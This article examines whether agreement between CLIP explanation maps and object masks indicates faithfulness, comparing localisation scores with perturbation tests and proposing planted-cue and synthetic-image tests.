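OpenImagesV7 has images with several classes, so it should be a better test of whether a map follows the text. Yet on ViT-B/16, Rollout, which doesn't use the text, scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM and clearly higher than AttentionCAM and the 2021 Chefer method, which all do. With scores this low, the effect of the cutoff may hide any benefit from following the text.

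Bu and Gandelsman note that earlier work concentrated on ImageNet-Segmentation. They instead tested a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder on PASCAL Context. Maps from attention heads alone had an mIoU of 24.7, maps from neurons alone had 16.5, and multiplying the two kinds of features did better than either. The 24.7 isn't comparable with the 54.50 for head decomposition on ImageNet-Segmentation, because the model differs and the task is harder. PASCAL Context requires comparing the maps for different class names at each pixel. Maps that don't depend on the text would give every class the same score at any given pixel, leaving no way to choose between them.

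## Whether agreement with object masks shows faithfulness

If a good mask score also showed that a map was faithful, researchers could use existing object outlines instead of perturbing images. Whether it does depends on how often CLIP's evidence for an object lies on that object. Outlines don't show this, so researchers need other evidence to justify using masks to test faithfulness.

### The case for masks

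CLIP's accuracy is the best evidence of whether it uses the object in a photograph. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and people photograph most breeds on the same sorts of lawns and sofas, so a model that relied on the background couldn't tell a beagle from a basset hound. The best of OpenAI's original CLIP models classified about three quarters of ImageNet correctly, so it probably relies at least partly on the object in most photographs. Agarwal and colleagues also attributed fewer than one in ten of CLIP's ImageNet errors to the background, although their count itself relies on an explanation map.

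A map that misses the object in such photographs is therefore suspect. In Zhao and colleagues' test on ImageNet-S, Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the object in only 18% of images. If the maps correctly marked the most influential spot, CLIP's strongest evidence would lie off the object in the other 82%. A model of this size misclassifies only about 30% of ImageNet, so in roughly half of all images CLIP would have to classify the object correctly while relying most on evidence outside it. It is much more plausible that the maps are wrong.

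Masks also need no fill, whereas black fill in the breast-scan comparison nearly erased the difference between good maps and a random order.

Comparison with object masks can also test a method designed around perturbation tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its map generator on the deletion and insertion objectives themselves, so good scores on those tests prove little. It also compares the maps with object masks on ImageNet-Segmentation, using a ViT-B/32 classifier, and treats the result as evidence that the maps are not an artefact of the training. This check is sensible because a map that only marked scattered pixels that disrupt the classifier would not be expected to follow an object's outline.

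These arguments mostly support using masks to reject maps, and are less useful for ranking the maps that pass. When two maps both highlight the dog, the one with the higher overlap usually covers more of the dog, including parts that CLIP may not have used.

### What a mask leaves out

*What You See is What You Classify* (2022), which trains a network to explain image classifiers, acknowledges that its own segmentation scores assume an ideal map covers the whole object, when a classifier may need only the face. Suppose a dog covers 60 patches, its head covers 20 of them, and CLIP uses only the head. A map that marks exactly the head is faithful but has an IoU of 1/3 with the dog's mask, while a map that marks the whole dog has an IoU of 1 even though it includes 40 patches CLIP doesn't use.

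Agreement with an object mask can't show which part of the object a model relied on. Zhao and colleagues computed Grad-ECLIP maps for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, and found that CLIP's map highlighted the fish's body while BLIP's highlighted the fins. Both areas are part of the fish, so a pointing game would still count two hits if the maps were swapped and each was attributed to the wrong model.

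Some papers treat overlap with object masks as a kind of faithfulness. *SL-CBM* (2026), which trains models to reason through named concepts, measures "locality faithfulness" by comparing maps with masks. Where a dataset has no masks, it alters the image according to the map and measures the change in the class probability. "Locality faithfulness" therefore refers to two different properties, depending on whether the dataset has masks.

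Zhao and colleagues interpret localisation tests more cautiously, even though their own method does very well on them. They describe these tests as mainly "a rationalization of the CLIP prediction". A rationalisation is a reason that sounds right whether or not it was the real one. They add that good localisation doesn't necessarily indicate faithfulness as measured by deletion and insertion. Readers can use their tables to check how much the results of the two kinds of test differ.

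### How well the two kinds of test agree

Zhao and colleagues report perturbation scores and mask scores for the same nine maps. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order them. If d is the difference between a map's two ranks and n is the number of maps, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. IMD on ImageNet and the pointing game rank the methods in the same order, except that MaskCLIP and the 2021 Chefer method are swapped. Σ d² is therefore 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/720, or 0.98. The table gives the correlations for all five mask scores. IMD uses the true class on ImageNet, and caption and image retrieval on COCO, both at top 1.

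| Mask score on ImageNet-S | With ImageNet IMD | With COCO IMD |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| AP | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| IoU | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Energy pointing game | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The first column shows more agreement than one would expect from Zhao and colleagues' warning. For these nine maps on ImageNet, the pointing game gives almost the same ranking as perturbation.

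The two scores with the highest correlations, AP and the pointing game, depend only on how a map orders the pixels, as IMD does. The other three also depend on the size of the values. Much of the disagreement between IoU and IMD comes from CLIP Surgery, which ranks first on IoU because it covers the object evenly, but third on IMD. Grad-ECLIP ranks first on IMD and third on IoU. Part of the gap between IoU and IMD may therefore reflect how concentrated the maps are rather than which regions they rank highest.

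All five correlations are lower for COCO. With nine items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, and three of the five fall short of that. The masks come from ImageNet photographs, so this column compares the maps' behaviour on two different sets of images and two kinds of text. The lower correlations therefore don't show that masks stop predicting faithfulness when the text is a whole caption. Even the two IMD scores correlate at only 0.80 with each other. COCO has its own object outlines, and scoring the same maps on them would remove the difference in images.

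#### How far to trust the correlations

These correlations are based on only nine maps, two of which are versions of Grad-ECLIP. Without those two, the correlation of ImageNet IMD is 0.96 with the pointing game and 0.89 with IoU, while the correlation of COCO IMD with IoU falls from 0.53 to 0.43. Removing only CLIP Surgery instead raises it to 0.71, so a single method can change whether the agreement looks weak or fairly good.

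The correlations on ImageNet are also high partly because raw attention and Rollout, two very poor maps, rank last and second to last on IMD, the pointing game, AP and IoU. Among the five maps with the best ImageNet IMD, which are the ones a researcher would have to choose between, IMD's correlation with the pointing game is still 0.90, but its correlation with IoU is only 0.60.

A correlation across methods also doesn't show whether mask agreement and perturbation scores agree on individual images. A method might point at the dog in 89% of photographs and have the best average IMD, yet score badly on perturbation tests in the photographs where it points at the dog. Ruling this out would require scores for each image, but the published tables contain only averages.

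#### A tie on one test and a fivefold gap on another

Bousselham and colleagues' results give less support for using masks to test faithfulness. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, LeGrad nearly tied with head decomposition under perturbation but scored five times as high on OpenImagesV7. If mask agreement measured faithfulness, the perturbation scores should have differed more, although the fixed threshold may explain much of the gap on OpenImagesV7.

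The perturbation and segmentation scores also agree only loosely for the other maps in the same tables. If the perturbation score is the negative area minus the positive area, both computed with the true class, its rank correlation with the OpenImagesV7 score over all seven maps is 0.47 for ViT-B/16, 0.39 for ViT-L/14 and 0.75 for ViT-H/14. Here too, the images differ, since the perturbation tests used ImageNet.

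ImageNet-Segmentation avoids most of that difference because its photographs come from ImageNet. Six of the maps appear in both tests under the same names. Their perturbation scores correlate with mAP at 0.89, but their correlation with mIoU depends on which mIoU score is used for head decomposition. It is 0.89 with the 54.50 that Gandelsman and colleagues report, and 0.09 with the 40.26 that Bousselham and colleagues report, which would suggest that mIoU is almost useless as a sign of faithfulness. Some other rows, particularly Grad-CAM, may describe different versions of a method, so neither figure should be given much weight.

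Mask scores that need no threshold generally track perturbation scores on ImageNet. This is roughly what we would expect if CLIP usually relies on the main object in ImageNet photographs, because a map that highlights the object would then also highlight most of the evidence. The agreement may not hold for images where the evidence lies outside the main object.

### When the evidence is not the object

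The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the text descriptions that TextSpan had assigned to CLIP's attention heads and manually selected the heads related to places. One had the descriptions "Urban park greenery" and "Urban subway station". They replaced these heads' direct contributions to the image vector with an average, then measured accuracy on whichever group of images CLIP handled worst. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads five times and kept the best result.

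| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best random removal | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

On ViT-L-14, accuracy rose by 25.2 points, compared with 10.0 points for the best random removal of heads. The 15.2-point difference is good evidence that the background was causing this model to make errors. The differences for the other two models are in the same direction but much smaller, at 5.2 and 6.3 points.

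For many of these pictures, a faithful explanation of CLIP's answer has to include the background. A method that always outlined the bird would get excellent mask scores but hide the cause of the errors. The experiment measured accuracy and did not score any maps, so it does not show which methods would have exposed the problem.

The usual mask test might not expose CLIP's reliance on the background, because it uses the map for the true class. Suppose CLIP calls a waterbird in a forest a landbird because the forest raised the score for "landbird". The forest may not have affected the score for "waterbird", so a faithful map for "waterbird" could highlight only the bird and pass the test. The forest would appear only in the map for "landbird" or in the difference between the two maps, and a mask test normally computes neither.

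Writing in the picture raises a different problem. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Parts of CLIP seem to specialise in recognising writing. For one head in ViT-L, the top five descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues found were all of photos with a particular letter, the first three being V, F and D.

In the picture of an apple labelled "iPod", a faithful map for "an iPod" would presumably mark the label, but a segmentation test would never include this map because the picture contains no iPod. For "an apple", the label may well lie inside the apple's outline, so a map that wrongly marked the label would still score as a hit. Similarly, if a photographed product has its name printed on the front, a map that marks the lettering falls inside the product's mask whether CLIP read the name or recognised the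 shape. Agreement with the mask therefore doesn't show what kind of evidence CLIP used, and a map can fail the test because it is faithful.

### Two studies that measured both properties

Two papers from October 2026 each report localisation and perturbation scores. Neither used CLIP, but both show how changing the way a model is trained affects the scores.

Akter and colleagues added a training term for consistent maps to a brain-scan classifier, which clearly improved localisation but had mixed results on perturbation tests. Their results for separate tumour types cast doubt on the idea that an accurate model must rely on the object. Without the extra term, the classifier was right on 94.87% of pituitary tumours, but the map's highest point lay inside the tumour in only 7.13% of those scans, and only 3.21% of the map's total value fell inside it.

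These poorly localised pituitary maps nevertheless had the best deletion area of the three tumour types, 0.07 compared with 0.39 for glioma and 0.69 for meningioma. They also had the best score for removing whole regions (0.91 against 0.42 and 0.44) but the worst insertion area (0.43 against 0.81 and 0.96). The maps may have correctly found evidence outside the tumour. Alternatively, the network's confidence in "pituitary" may drop sharply whenever any part of the scan is missing, which would lower both the deletion and insertion areas. Comparing these results with deletion and insertion in a random order would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

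The first reading is at least plausible for this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type can be predicted from parts of these scans outside the tumour, using cues that include the anatomy and how people selected the slices. The three tumour types have typical locations, so the surroundings can reveal more about the label than they would in photographs of a hundred dog breeds on similar lawns. A model's accuracy is weaker evidence that it uses the object when other parts of the picture could also reveal the answer.

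Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localisation and reliance as separate results, along with whatever property the training was meant to improve. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) does something similar for image segmentation models. It measures how far confidence falls when a map's top pixels are deleted and, separately, how much of the map's value lies outside the target.

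#### Training with captions

The second October paper, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026), is closer to CLIP because it concerns learning from language. Kibria and Lafond took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained two versions of it on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One learned to name the species, and the other learned to provide the input from which a mostly frozen language model wrote captions describing the bird. They then trained both to classify species under the same settings. Final accuracy was similar, at 85.66% for the version trained first on labels and 84.73% for the one trained first on captions.

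For each version, they computed ordinary Rollout and a gradient-weighted variant. They masked patches with the median colour of the training images and recorded the probability of the correct species. CUB-200 has object masks and marked body parts, so they could also measure two things. The first is the share of a map's value that falls on the background. The second is the average value near the marked parts divided by the average over the rest of the bird. The row for negative minus positive area is computed from their figures.

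| Score | Gradient-weighted, labels | Gradient-weighted, captions | Rollout, labels | Rollout, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive area (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Negative area (higher is better) | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.714 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.662 | 0.624 |
| Share on background (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Body parts relative to rest of bird (higher is better) | 1.134 | 1.225 | 1.102 | 1.113 |

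Every localisation score improved with captions. Kibria and Lafond also interpret the lower positive area as a sign of improved faithfulness, and they describe the version trained on labels as more robust when low-importance patches are removed.

A simpler explanation for the perturbation scores is that the caption-trained version loses confidence faster whichever patches are missing. This would lower both the positive and negative areas, as observed. Subtracting the positive area from the negative area is a safer way to compare two models, because a random removal order scores about zero for either model. By this measure, the maps became slightly worse on CUB-200 while their localisation improved. The same happened with a larger transformer.

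Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs covering 37 breeds. Captions again reduced the share on the background, from 0.528 to 0.479 for the gradient-weighted maps. Both areas fell again, but negative minus positive area rose from 0.400 to 0.445. Localisation therefore improved by about the same amount on both datasets, while the difference in area fell slightly on one and rose slightly on the other. The paper's very low p-values concern each score separately, so they don't test whether the two scores improve together.

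Like the brain-scan study, this one compares maps of different models. If the method works, a model that relies more on the bird should produce maps that fall more on the bird, so better localisation would reflect a real difference between the models. CLIP users mostly want to know whether the better-localised of two maps of the same model is also the more faithful.

### Tests that could decide

To check whether a map is faithful, a tester needs images for which something is known about what CLIP used. Object masks can help if the tester uses them to choose which part of an image to alter, instead of to score the map. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this with a vision-language model. It adds noise to the foreground or the background of its test images and measures how much accuracy falls, which shows directly which of the two the model relies on more.

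The tester could hide the object in every image, record how far CLIP's score falls, and sort the images by that fall. A faithful method should highlight the object more often in images where the score falls a lot than in images where it barely changes. A method that localises the object equally well in both groups is finding objects whether or not CLIP uses them. The test takes one extra pass through the image encoder per image and needs no new annotation. The hidden region keeps the object's shape, which may itself affect the score, so the tester should repeat the test with a different fill.

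#### The true mask as a map

One can also run a perturbation test on the true mask as if it were an explanation map. *What You See is What You Classify* lists the true mask as a reference, alongside masks that cover nothing or everything. One of its scores rewards masks that mark a small area while keeping the classifier's confidence high. The true mask doesn't always score best, because a much smaller area can be enough for the classifier.

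An object mask ranks all its patches equally, so it gives no order for removing them in an ordinary deletion test. Comparing the mask and the map at a single point on the curve avoids this problem. If the dog covers 60 patches, the tester hides those 60 in one copy of the image and the map's 60 highest-ranked patches in another. If CLIP's score falls by 0.08 with the dog hidden and by 0.10 with the map's patches hidden, the map's patches matter more to the score, and changing the map to fit the dog better would probably make it less faithful. If the two drops were reversed, the map would be missing parts of the dog that CLIP uses.

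The shape of the removed regions could distort the comparison, since scattered holes tend to disrupt CLIP more than compact ones. Moving the same two patterns to random positions would show how much of the difference comes from shape alone.

#### Planted cues

A tester can also add a cue whose effect is easy to measure. Written words suit CLIP well:

1. Record CLIP's score for a photograph and a text such as "an iPod".
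2. Paste a small label with that word into the photograph and record the score again. The difference is the label's effect.
3. Compute the map for the labelled photograph and add up its values over the label.
4. Repeat with fainter labels, other words and a meaningless scribble of the same size, and compare the map's values with the measured effects.

The original photograph shows the picture without the cue, so the test doesn't need a fill for removed pixels. The test can also check magnitudes, which deletion and insertion can't. If a clear label raises the score by 0.06 and a faint one by 0.02, the map should give the clear label about three times as much attribution. If the scribble has no effect, it should get almost none, so a method that marks anything with high contrast will fail. A word that lowers the score should get a negative value, which most of the methods compared on CLIP can't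 produce because they set negative values to zero.

The tester also chooses where to paste the label. *READ* (2026), a study of maps for video models, observes that annotated objects tend to lie near the centre of the image, and it includes controls that ignore the content of the clip. A pasted label can go anywhere, so a map gains nothing from favouring the centre. The test's weakness is that a pasted label is an unusual kind of evidence, so a method could handle labels well and still go wrong on fur or grass.

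#### Synthetic images

FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses more natural evidence. Its computer-generated birds are made of separate parts, so a tester can render the same bird without its beak and leave no hole in the image. The drop in the model's score measures the beak's effect. The tester can repeat this for each part and compare the effects with the map's values on those parts.

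In their supplement, Bousselham and colleagues compare explanation methods on several scores. Single deletion measures how well a map's ranking of an object's parts matches the effects of removing them one at a time. LeGrad got 0.77, Rollout 0.76, Chefer's relevance propagation 0.74 and Grad-CAM 0.70. Target sensitivity measures whether the map shifts to the right parts when the tester asks about a different class. LeGrad got 0.97, Chefer's method 0.95, Grad-CAM 0.48 and Rollout 0. Rollout's zero is expected because it never uses the class. It still ranks the parts about as well as the best methods when only one class is in question, and it could similarly do well on segmentation tests with one central object.

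They ran this test on a vision transformer that the dataset's creators supply, not on CLIP, and none of the comparisons of CLIP maps in the earlier sections include such a test. The test would need some adaptation for CLIP, because the species are invented and CLIP has no text for them. A tester could instead use descriptions such as "a bird with a red beak", render the bird with and without that beak, and check that CLIP's score changes before evaluating the maps.
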